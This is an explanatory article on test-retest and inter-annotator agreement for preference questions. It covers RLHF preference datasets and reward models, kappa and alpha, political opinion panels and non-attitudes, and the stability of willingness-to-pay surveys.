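# Test-retest reliability and annotator disagreement on unfamiliar preference questions

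## What a preference question measures and how agreement is counted

A preference question asks a person to choose between options or to rate one. Pollsters put such questions to voters, and economists put them to people who might have to pay for a cleaner river or a safer road. AI developers put them to annotators, people who answer preference questions or label items for a dataset. An annotator typically reads two chatbot answers and marks the better one. The responses inform public policy or help train AI systems, usually on the assumption that the same people would answer the same way a week later.

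Researchers can test that assumption. Test-retest reliability, also known as intra-annotator agreement, is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same query again. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same answer to the same query. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, for instance as offensive or not offensive. Two workers gave a text the same label 66.7% of the time. A worker repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, so about a quarter of the labels changed. Agreement would probably have been higher on a random sample, because the researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

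### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a typical AI preference query from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many chatbots. A user asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, and the training record consists of the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

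Developers collect comparisons because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when tone or harmlessness matters. A collection of these choices or ratings is called a preference dataset. Developers use it to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. The reward model is often a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for each answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Slips and misreadings in the comparisons influence the chatbot through the same process as considered judgments.

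The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of choosing A over B rises with the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that an annotator chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference, so a reward score has no meaning on its own. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 7 of 10 annotators chose A, the best fit for that query alone is a difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, at which the formula gives 70%.

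This calculation does not depend on who the ten annotators were. Ten people who would each choose A seven times in ten can produce the same ten choices as a group of seven firm supporters of A and three firm supporters of B. When they do, the reward model learns the same 0.85.

### Why most annotators answer only once

Few preference datasets have as many as ten annotators per query. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four for each, two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it for training experiments and kept one of the four annotations at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare groups of annotators but also found too little overlap in the data. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, provides aggregated scores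 with no record of which annotator gave which rating.

Cost is part of the explanation. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, fewer than 20 annotators worked for roughly nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. A second pass over the same pairs would have roughly doubled the cost without adding new pairs.

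Collecting only one answer per pair also has a statistical justification. A reward model does not need a correct label for any particular query, because it learns from many similar ones. If annotators err at random, their errors tend to cancel, so a developer can reasonably prefer a thousand pairs with one label each to five hundred with two. But a dataset of single answers gives the developer very little means of checking whether the errors are random.

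Repeat answers from the same person are even rarer. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that report them, over half on machine translation. In most of those papers, annotators seem to have seen the repeated items within a single session, so they may have remembered their first answers.

### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, has a small example that serves for this and for two other common measures. Two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items. If each judgement is a choice between A and B, their answers tally as follows:

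| | Owen chose A | Owen chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg chose A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg chose B | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Meg and Owen both chose A once and both chose B five times, so their percent agreement is 60%. Because both choose B most of the time, they would often match even if they answered without looking at the items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

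kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person chooses each option. Meg chose A in 2 of 10 cases and Owen in 4 of 10, so they would both choose A by chance 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, and both choose B 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 56%, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so Meg and Owen agree barely more than chance would predict.

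Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha's expected disagreement comes from pooling all twenty answers, 14 for B and 6 for A. Two answers drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Meg and Owen differ on 4 of 10 items, so alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095. James describes alpha and kappa as mathematically equivalent for two annotators who label every item with unordered categories. That is slightly too strong, since kappa is 0.091 here and alpha is 0.095. The gap widens when the two annotators use the options at very different rates, because only alpha treats annotators as interchangeable. Alpha is useful in practice because it works with any number of annotators, with missing answers, and with rating scales on which a near miss should count as partial agreement.

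When almost every answer is the same, correcting for chance can put kappa near zero even though annotators agree on nearly everything. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, had two annotators check whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations written for a test of AI assistants. One accepted 397 and the other 394. They rejected none of the same situations, so they disagreed on nine and agreed on 97.75%. Two people accepting at those rates would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.010. In another check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations and the other accepted 199. Agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was exactly zero.

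Both numbers are correct. The annotators agreed that nearly everything was fine but showed no agreement about which cases were the exceptions. That disagreement is a concern for researchers who care about the exceptions, but not for those who only want to know whether the material is usable overall.

Preference data tend to split more evenly, and in that case percent agreement and kappa carry the same information. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. When annotators use two options about equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement minus one, which here gives 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428.

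### Response stability is not retest agreement

Studies that ask a person the same question many times often report response stability, which is the share of the person's answers that match their most frequent answer. With two options, it ranges from 50% to 100%. People can easily confuse response stability with retest agreement, but response stability is nearly always higher.

A person who picks A with probability 0.86 whenever the question comes up has a stability of 86%. Two of their answers match if they pick A both times or B both times, which happens with probability 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76. So they contradict their earlier answer about one time in four, although they stray from their usual answer only one time in seven.

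| Response stability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 86% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest agreement | 50% | 52% | 58% | 68% | 76% | 82% | 100% |

In the other direction, a retest agreement of *a* corresponds to a stability of (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2. This conversion assumes that each answer is a fresh draw, but people who remember their earlier answer will match it more often. It also assumes equal stability on every query. If a person is perfectly stable on half the queries and 72% stable on the rest, average stability is still 86% but retest agreement rises to 80%. A short run of repeats also overstates stability. In ten flips of a fair coin, for example, the more frequent side comes up about 62% of the time on average, not 50%.

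The same arithmetic applies to agreement between people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. That bound looks too low, because a model that always picked the option most experts favour would match a single expert more often than two experts match each other. If the experts split in the same proportion on every query, the model would match a single expert about 83% of the time.

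### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and close

Low agreement of either sort is often put down to the question being "hard". This covers at least three different situations.

An unfamiliar question is about something the person has not experienced or thought about before. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot with long-term memory might be asked whether it should bring up an illness they mentioned months ago. The question is clear, and they may come to care a good deal about it, but they have no experience to draw on. Some people in this position answer without having an opinion (a non-attitude), while others form one on the spot from whatever the wording draws attention to (a constructed preference).

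An ambiguous query has more than one reasonable reading. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. An annotator choosing the better paraphrase of that sentence must first decide what it means. In AI work, the instruction itself is often ambiguous. When an annotator compares answers to a medical question, "Which answer is better?" might mean better for a frightened patient or better for a nurse.

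A close call is a query whose options the person values almost equally. For example, a person may find two summaries of a newspaper article familiar, clear, and about equally good. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between their scores is then near zero and each is chosen about half the time, even though the person understands both.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence on close calls. Participants compared two chatbot answers and rated one as much better or slightly better, or the two as about equal. Ten of them repeated the task after three days. They favoured the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". With 75 comparisons in all, the gap could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. The researchers excluded the slight preferences when they later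 tested models.

Many preference datasets could not support that step, because they use forced choice, which allows no tie or abstention. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that this format gives a choice made in conflict or indifference the same weight as a decisive one.

The remedy depends on why an annotator finds a query hard to answer. Information or experience may settle an unfamiliar query, and rewording may settle an ambiguous one. Neither helps much with a close call, where "no preference" may be the accurate answer. A query can also be unfamiliar, ambiguous and a close call at once.

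### Reliability and validity

Chew and colleagues treat labelling as a form of measurement and use a long-standing model from survey research, in which the observed answer equals a true value plus an error. For example, someone who watched three hours of television a day last week might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. In this tradition, reliability is the proportion of the variation in answers that comes from differences in the true values, while validity is whether the answers measure what the researcher wants to know.

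An annotator's answers can be perfectly reliable but invalid. Suppose the instructions ask for the more helpful answer, and one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "detailed". That annotator picks the longer answer every time, and again a month later. Retest agreement is 100%, but the dataset records a preference for length rather than helpfulness. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with a fact-checking task in which an annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false on both trials.

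Agreement between people does not reveal a misreading they share. James points out that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material, and that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. For example, if a developer tells annotators to prefer the longer answer, kappa will be very high.

### Noise and value disagreement

Noise is variation in answers that would not recur if the same person answered again under the same conditions. Persistent disagreement is disagreement between people that remains when each of them answers again. Value disagreement is persistent disagreement that arises because people weigh considerations differently, not because they read the question differently. An annotator who reads "more helpful" as "longer" disagrees persistently with colleagues, but perhaps not about values.

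Averaging is the right way to handle noise. If everyone favours A and each person picks it with probability 0.86, a single answer is wrong 14% of the time, but the majority of five independent answers is wrong only about 2% of the time. If instead 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, collecting a thousand answers gives a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the other 40% still prefer B. A chatbot trained to produce A then goes against the preference of that large minority, when it might have offered different people different answers. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues on similar grounds that dataset builders should stop discarding such variation, though the variation it covers also includes cases where several answers are merely plausible.

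Treating noise as value disagreement also causes problems, because a developer who tailors a chatbot to each user's single recorded choice will partly be tailoring it to noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one-time, anonymous forced choices cannot show whether disagreement should be treated as noise or as a difference in values.

Asking people again helps with noise, but it may not reveal why the remaining disagreement persists. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that a text is probably subjective if annotators disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they neither agree with one another nor repeat themselves. To test this, two researchers labelled texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to either kind of agreement, and the two researchers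 often disagreed on the labels, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The experiment was small, at 50 texts per task, but it may also have failed for a reason that more texts would not fix. An annotator can settle on one reading of an ambiguous text and return to it two weeks later, and the agreement figures cannot distinguish this from a firmly held view.

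## Political opinion panels: the same questions put to the same people over four years

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers from the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same sample of American adults about the same policy statements. One was that the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". They asked whether each person had an opinion on the statement and, if so, whether they agreed or disagreed. This panel, a survey that returns to the same people, started a dispute about what opinion polls measure.

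*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 (65%) took the same side in two successive interviews. Coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. A retest agreement of 65% implies a response stability of about 77% if everyone was equally stable. Converse thought members of Congress would have managed 18 in 20, but he inferred this from their votes, not from repeated interviews.

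*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, puts the correlations between answers two years apart at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that everybody kept their position relative to everybody else, and 0 means that the first answer did not help predict the second. School desegregation was the most stable issue, followed by fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing, guaranteed jobs, staying out of other countries' problems, federal aid to schools, economic aid to poorer countries, and keeping soldiers overseas. The statement about power and housing was the least stable, with a correlation of only 0.24 between 1956 and 1958. Party loyalty was far more stable than every policy issue.

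Converse explained this order by arguing that answers become less stable as the subject moves further from people's lives. Most people care about jobs and have feelings about racial groups, but few had thought about who should run power companies, and many would never think about it again until the next interview. The statement about power companies was also unclear about who stood to gain, so it was hard to tell whether the instability came from unfamiliarity or ambiguity.

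### Fixed opinions and coin flips

Converse found that a person's 1956 answer predicted their 1960 answer as well as their 1958 answer did. If answers had changed because people changed their minds, more should have changed over four years than over two. For example, if everyone had the same chance of switching sides in each two-year period, a correlation of 0.4 over two years would fall to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four.

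He proposed a "black and white" model in which, on any issue, one group gives the same fixed opinion every time and everyone else answers as though flipping a coin. Neither group's answers depend on how much time has passed, so the correlation between answers is the same over two years as over four. Its size depends on the share of people in each group.

The model also predicts the answers in a third interview. Suppose that 200 of 800 people have fixed opinions, evenly divided between the two sides, and the other 600 answer each time as if flipping a coin. Between the first and second interviews, 300 of the coin-flippers switch sides. That leaves 500 people who gave the same answer twice, the 200 with fixed opinions and the other 300 coin-flippers. The switchers' second and third answers should have a correlation of zero. Of the 500 who didn't switch, 350 should give the same answer again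 (all 200 with fixed opinions and half of the 300 coin-flippers), for a correlation of 0.40.

Converse tried this first on the power and housing question, where he expected few real changes of mind. He predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and found 0.004 and 0.49. The second match is hard to assess because Converse does not show how he arrived at 0.47. With evenly split two-way answers, an overall correlation of 0.24 leads to a prediction of 0.39. The prediction of zero does not require this calculation, and the data support it.

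The other issues fitted less well, with pairs such as 0.07 and 0.35. Converse attributed this to a small third group who really had changed their minds and would therefore tend to repeat their most recent answer. For power and housing, he estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion, after excluding people who answered at random and those who had at some point said they had no opinion. Researchers came to call answers given without a real opinion non-attitudes.

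### Vague minds or vague questions

Achen (1975) reanalysed the panel and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the vagueness of the questions. In his account, people have stable attitudes, and each answer reflects the person's attitude plus a new error. Someone mildly in favour of private power companies but uneasy about private landlords might agree with the statement one year and disagree the next, depending on which they had in mind.

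Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, treated each answer as a sample from the range of answers a person might give. They argued that the estimate that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes was a severe undercount. Smith objected that Pierce and Rose had assumed what they needed to show. If every change of answer counts as scatter around a stable attitude, no amount of change could be evidence that the attitude is missing.

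The third interview does not settle this dispute, because a population with no coin-flippers can produce the same results. Suppose half the population leans toward one answer and half toward the other, and each person gives the answer they lean toward 75% of the time.

| | 25% have fixed opinions, 75% flip a coin | Everyone leans, and answers accordingly 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in interviews 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
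| Of those, same side again in interview 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Of those who switched, second answer repeated in interview 3 | 50% | 50% |

People who have answered once each way have not shown which way they lean, so their second answer predicts their third no better than their first does. Converse's zero is therefore good evidence against widespread changes of mind, but it is equally compatible with stable attitudes reported with error. He partly conceded this in a note, writing that other models could describe the power and housing answers, but that it seemed absurd for one question to leave so many people in perfect conflict. He wrote that people with weaker leanings in one direction were "not necessary" to explain the data, which may be true but does not show that there were none. A fourth interview would separate the two populations in the table only slightly, with 34% of the first giving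 the same answer four times, against 32% of the second.

If everyone leans toward an answer, a pollster can find out what people think by asking again or by averaging several related questions. This won't work if three-quarters are choosing at random, because more questions will only produce more random answers.

Looking at who changes sides can help decide between the two accounts. Vague questions should affect everybody, whereas random answering should be most common among people who know or care little about the issue. Converse found that when people had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, their answers on it began to approach the stability of party loyalty. But Achen and another critic, Robert Erikson, found no relationship between the stability of people's answers and their education, political interest or similar traits, and Smith got essentially the same result when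 he repeated the analysis.

Smith did not think this ruled out non-attitudes, because general interest in politics is a poor guide to interest in a particular issue. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose work he reviews, found that people who considered a specific issue important answered questions about it more consistently.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Researchers can test more directly whether people answer without having an opinion by asking about something that does not exist. The political scientist George Bishop asked whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented. According to a 2019 University of Cincinnati notice titled *Vanity Fair*, a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, and Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions". A later question about a fictitious "1995 Social Security Reform Act" drew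 opinions from 22 to 25% of respondents, according to Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*. Smith reports similar figures for two real but very obscure laws, on which 26 to 31% of a national sample gave opinions.

These experiments show that a substantial minority will give an opinion on something they cannot have considered. They give less support to the idea that such people answer at random, as if flipping a coin. One of the obscure laws, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but many of its supporters seem to have reasoned that they favoured controlling inflation and that this sounded like a law for doing so. Smith suggests that people who answer this way would be somewhat consistent over time, because their general outlook would lead them to the same guess. Their answers would be reliable but not valid, because they reflect an opinion about what the law's name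 suggests rather than about the law itself.

Some of these answers come from the pressure of the interview. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked people about three invented issues, using different question formats. They concluded that people answer in large part because of how the question is asked and how interviewers handle "don't know". On real issues, Schuman and Presser found that offering "don't know" as an option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In 1978 the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they did not know was 4.7% without a "don't know" option and 22.4% with one.

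An option of this kind does not remove every non-attitude. The interviewers in the 1956–1960 panel told people that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on every issue. Roughly a third took no side on power and housing, but the answers that looked like coin flips came from people who had passed up that chance. (Forced-choice labelling of AI outputs does not offer even that.)

Some people who take the option do have an attitude. Among people who took no side in the panel, 34% in 1956 and 41% in 1960 said they were unsure or that it depended, rather than that they had no opinion. On power and housing in 1958, 29% of the undecided were very interested in politics, compared with 16% of those with no opinion. Converse counted both kinds of answer as non-attitudes in his model. Krosnick (2002), in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, argues more generally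 that "no opinion" answers rarely mean that the person has no opinion.

### Reasons on both sides

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that people construct preferences on real political issues from whatever comes to mind, much as someone does when judging a law by its name. They propose that most people have reasons, which they call considerations, for favouring either side of most issues, and answer an interviewer's question from whichever considerations are uppermost in their minds. Someone may therefore switch sides because a different reason occurred to them, even if they know the issue and understand the wording.

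The order of questions can influence which reasons occur to people. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers asked beforehand whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The question about communist reporters was no vaguer in this order, but people had just been thinking about fairness between the two countries.

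An earlier study, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), examined the considerations behind people's answers. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May 1987 and reached 360 of them again in June. They asked about a guaranteed standard of living, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half the sample said what came to mind before answering each question, and the other half explained their thinking afterwards. In May, one schoolteacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

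Such conflicts were common. Depending on the issue, 61% to 79% of the people who gave their thoughts before answering mentioned at least one reason on each side over the two interviews. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most unstable answers come from people with nothing to say.

People who repeated their reasons also tended to repeat their answers. Among those who explained themselves after answering, everyone who raised three or more of the same points in both interviews gave the same answer both times, compared with 73% to 89% of those who raised none of the same points. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only 11 to 13 people per issue repeated three or more points, and people who have just given an answer may look for reasons to support it. In the half of the sample who gave their thoughts before answering, repeating the same points made little difference.

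The considerations account makes no new prediction for a third interview. If a person's mix of reasons stays the same, each answer is a fresh draw with the same odds, as in the right-hand column of the table above. Zaller and Feldman cite panels with three and five interviews in which almost all instability was random, with little lasting change. Their account proposes a source for that randomness. It also makes noise harder to distinguish from opinion, because the teacher's two answers contradict each other but each rests on a reason the teacher may well hold.

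### Knowing which positions go together

Smith had argued that researchers were using the wrong measure of political knowledge. Decades later, *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) used a better one and found a much clearer result. Its data came from panels in the United States and Britain that asked people for their own position on each issue and for those of the parties or candidates. A person counted as knowing the parties' or candidates' positions if they placed the more liberal one to the left of its rival in both interviews.

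In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the researchers combined each person's answers to four economic questions into a single score. The correlation between the 1972 and 1976 scores was 0.88 among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four questions and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. General political knowledge made much less difference, with a correlation of 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who relied on general measures of knowledge, had found little relationship between knowledge and stability.

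Even people who knew where their party stood had unstable opinions on most issues if they disagreed with it, though there were a few exceptions, such as abortion and marijuana. Freeder and colleagues first estimated that 25 to 50% of Americans had at least moderately stable views, meaning a correlation of 0.70 or more. But only 70 to 80% of people who knew their party's position on an issue agreed with it, which lowered the estimate to about 20 to 40%. These figures depend on the cutoff the researchers chose and come mainly from economic issues.

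Freeder and colleagues also test a popular argument for measurement error. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder had shown that people look much more stable when researchers average many questions on a topic, which suggested that people had held real opinions throughout. Freeder and colleagues point out that averaging cancels randomness of any kind, including wavering in the opinion itself. In the 1972–1976 panel, going from one question to four raised the average correlation from 0.43 to 0.61. Across their panels, however, the extra questions did little to raise the correlation among people who could not place the parties. If everyone had an underlying leaning, averaging should have raised the correlation for this group too.

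Averaging may give a more stable measure of the least knowledgeable people's opinions when there are enough questions. In another American panel, from 1992 to 1996, the correlation over time for the least politically knowledgeable fifth rose from 0.22 on single economic questions to 0.52 on an average of 25. For the most knowledgeable fifth, it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The bottom group was still much less stable, but random answers would have kept its correlation near zero. Neither Converse's division of people into two groups nor Achen's explanation that the questions are vague can account for both results.

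The stable answers are harder to interpret. Some people choose a party because it shares their view on an issue, while others adopt a view because their party holds it. Freeder and colleagues take no position on how many people do each. Someone in the second group can give the same answer four years apart without having weighed the policy, and might well change their answer if the party changed its position.

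### The wider picture from 544 questions

Most of this evidence concerns a few political issues. Kiley's doctoral dissertation at Duke University, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* (2021), extended the comparison to 544 questions from ten panels, including questions on religion, morality, family life and trust. For each question, Kiley used three answers per person to estimate the size of three groups: opinion holders, who stay on one side throughout; durable changers, who switch once; and vacillating changers, who construct a new answer each time.

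Kiley estimated that 51% of respondents were opinion holders on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, 44% vacillated and 5% had durably changed their minds. The General Social Survey included this prominent and familiar question repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Vacillators outnumbered opinion holders on most of the 544 questions. The 1956–1960 panel had the highest average level of vacillation, but it was not an outlier.

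Lasting change was rare, as Converse had found. The estimate was below 5% on about half the questions. The largest exceptions were unsurprising, such as opinions of Richard Nixon, which shifted heavily between 1972 and 1976, a period that included the Watergate scandal.

Kiley also checked whether everyone might have a stable attitude and report it with similar error, in which case answers should vary by about the same amount in each group. On the marriage question, the answers of vacillating changers varied about three times as much as those of opinion holders. The method creates part of that gap, because anyone who switches sides cannot count as an opinion holder. A person who leans 75% towards one side will often end up among the vacillating changers, so that group probably includes people with weak opinions as well as people with none. The groups also differed in how strongly they answered,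 which is more telling because the model doesn't force that result. On the marriage question, opinion holders chose a "strongly" option 73% of the time, compared with 25% for vacillating changers who gave an opinion.

People who gave stable answers to one question in the General Social Survey were only slightly more likely to give stable answers to another. Across 166 questions, the average correlation between being stable on one and being stable on another was 0.04. The stronger correlations were mostly between questions on related subjects, such as different questions about free speech. A pollster therefore cannot pick out respondents who are reliable on everything, because somebody with firm views on free speech may still be guessing about government spending.

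## Willingness to pay and choice surveys for goods people have never bought

Governments that weigh the cost of protecting a reef or offering a health service need to estimate what the reef or service is worth to people. Economists can usually look at what people pay, but many such goods have no market. In contingent valuation, a survey describes the good and asks each person how much they would pay for it, for example in extra tax. Some surveys let people name any amount. Others offer a card of amounts to choose from, or give one price and ask for a yes or no. *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty* (Braun, Rehdanz and Schmidt, 2016) reviews the known problems with each format. People find it hard to name an amount, the amounts on a card influence their answers, and people given one price tend to say yes to it.

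In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features (called attributes), usually including cost, instead of stating an amount. *Effects of Experience, Knowledge and Signals on Willingness to Pay* (LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2014) used this method to value cold-water corals off Norway. On one card, a household could pay 100 kroner a year to protect 5,000 square kilometres that mattered little to fish, pay 1,000 kroner to protect 10,000 square kilometres of important fish habitat, or pay nothing and keep the existing 2,445 square kilometres of protected area.

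The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to three options and splits each option's score into contributions from its attributes. Across the 397 responses, being important fish habitat raised an option's score by 0.712, and each extra 1,000 kroner lowered it by 0.453. The habitat was therefore worth 0.712/0.453 × 1,000, or about 1,570 kroner a year (roughly $260).

Few respondents can have considered this trade-off before. According to Hakai Magazine's *Valuing the Unknown*, fewer than 5% of Norwegians had heard of the corals, yet after a 15-minute presentation, respondents said they would pay €280 on average to protect them. Aanesen, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in *Willingness to pay for unfamiliar public goods* that this lack of awareness causes problems for such surveys. Economists usually assume that people already have a value for the good and that the survey only measures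 it. If so, people should give much the same answer when asked again, unless their circumstances have changed.

### Steady averages, unsteady individuals

Professional teeth cleaning is one of the most familiar kinds of health care, so it makes a useful baseline. Van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024), in *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, analysed the answers of 909 regular dental patients in Scotland and north-east England who were taking part in a trial. Patients marked the most they would pay on a card from £0 to £75, at the start and in each of the next three years. The average began at about £20 and, after adjustment for changes in circumstances, never moved by more than 35 pence.

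Individual answers changed much more. Only 15.6% of patients chose the same amount all four times, and 27.3% gave answers at least three steps apart on the card.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same amount as at the start | 43% | 40% | 38% |
| Chose the same amount or the next one up or down | 72% | 70% | 71% |
| Same amount, if all changes had been lasting | 43% | 26% | 21% |

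The share of patients still matching their first answer hardly fell. The last row, calculated from the study's figures, shows what would have happened if a fixed share of patients had really changed their minds each year and moved to a new amount at random. The share matching would have fallen quickly towards 19%, the level expected by chance. Most of the change in answers therefore looks like noise around a lasting value, as in Converse's political panel. Some of it may still be real, because slow drift between neighbouring amounts would produce a gentler decline.

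Studies of health states (descriptions of life with an illness or disability) show a similar pattern. One method, the standard gamble, asks what risk of death a person would accept for a chance of full health. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 20% values the state at 0.8, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2006) describes a study by Shiell and colleagues that used this and another method with 92 Australians, three times in five weeks. The generalisability coefficient was 0.55, so roughly 55% of the variation in answers came from lasting differences between people. Some individuals' values varied markedly, but this had no important effect on the group averages.

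Choice experiments give similar results. Meghani, Chittams and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, asked 241 American patients to choose between painkillers, and 201 of them did so again three months later. As a group, the patients ranked the five attributes in the same order of importance both times, with pain relief first and cost last, but the kappa between individuals' two rankings was only 0.28.

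Patients with strong preferences seemed more consistent. Of those who had given pain relief at least half of the total weight, 88% ranked it first or second on the retest. That figure partly reflects how popular pain relief was overall, since about 60% of the other patients also put it in their top two. Patients saw different sets of choices on the two occasions, which probably lowered agreement.

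Averages are stable because individual errors mostly cancel, as they can in a large preference dataset. If each dental patient's answer were typically £8 too high or too low, the average of 909 answers would be off by about £8/√909, or 27 pence. That is accurate enough for a cost-benefit analysis, which needs only the average, but a doctor can't use the average to learn what one patient prefers.

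An average can also stay stable across surveys of different people. Van der Pol and colleagues mention a study of cleaner tap water that ran three surveys over eight years and found no change in the value people put on reducing illness and death. Each survey asked new people, so the result doesn't show whether any individual would have repeated an answer.

Errors cancel out only when they differ from person to person. Braun and colleagues asked Germans about solar radiation management, a proposal to counteract climate change by injecting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. About three-quarters of the people in the main analysis had never heard of it. After watching an explanatory video, they chose between this method and more spending on renewable energy and efficiency, then stated how much extra they would pay each month for their choice. One sample gave a single amount, while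 the other gave a range from what they would definitely pay to the amount at which they would definitely refuse.

When part of each sample answered again, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.45 for single amounts and 0.42 for the midpoints of ranges. The survey dates imply a gap of about one month for the single amounts and one year for the ranges, although the paper reverses them at one point. Among people who took part both times, the averages fell by about a quarter, from €43 to €32 for single amounts and from €87 to €65 for midpoints, so something had pushed many answers down.

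Ranges and single amounts were about equally reliable, but the ranges were more valid. As one would expect, people who objected more to solar radiation management gave higher ranges for what they would pay to avoid it (a correlation of −0.24 between acceptance and the amount). The single amounts were almost unrelated to people's opinions of the technique.

### Repeating a choice within minutes

When a survey repeats a question in the same sitting, changed circumstances can explain little of the difference between the two answers. Kumar, Tele and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, had 153 pregnant adolescents in Nairobi choose between packages of depression care that differed in eight attributes, such as who ran the sessions and whether participants received transport money. When the survey repeated one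 of the choices, 57.9% of the second answers matched the first.

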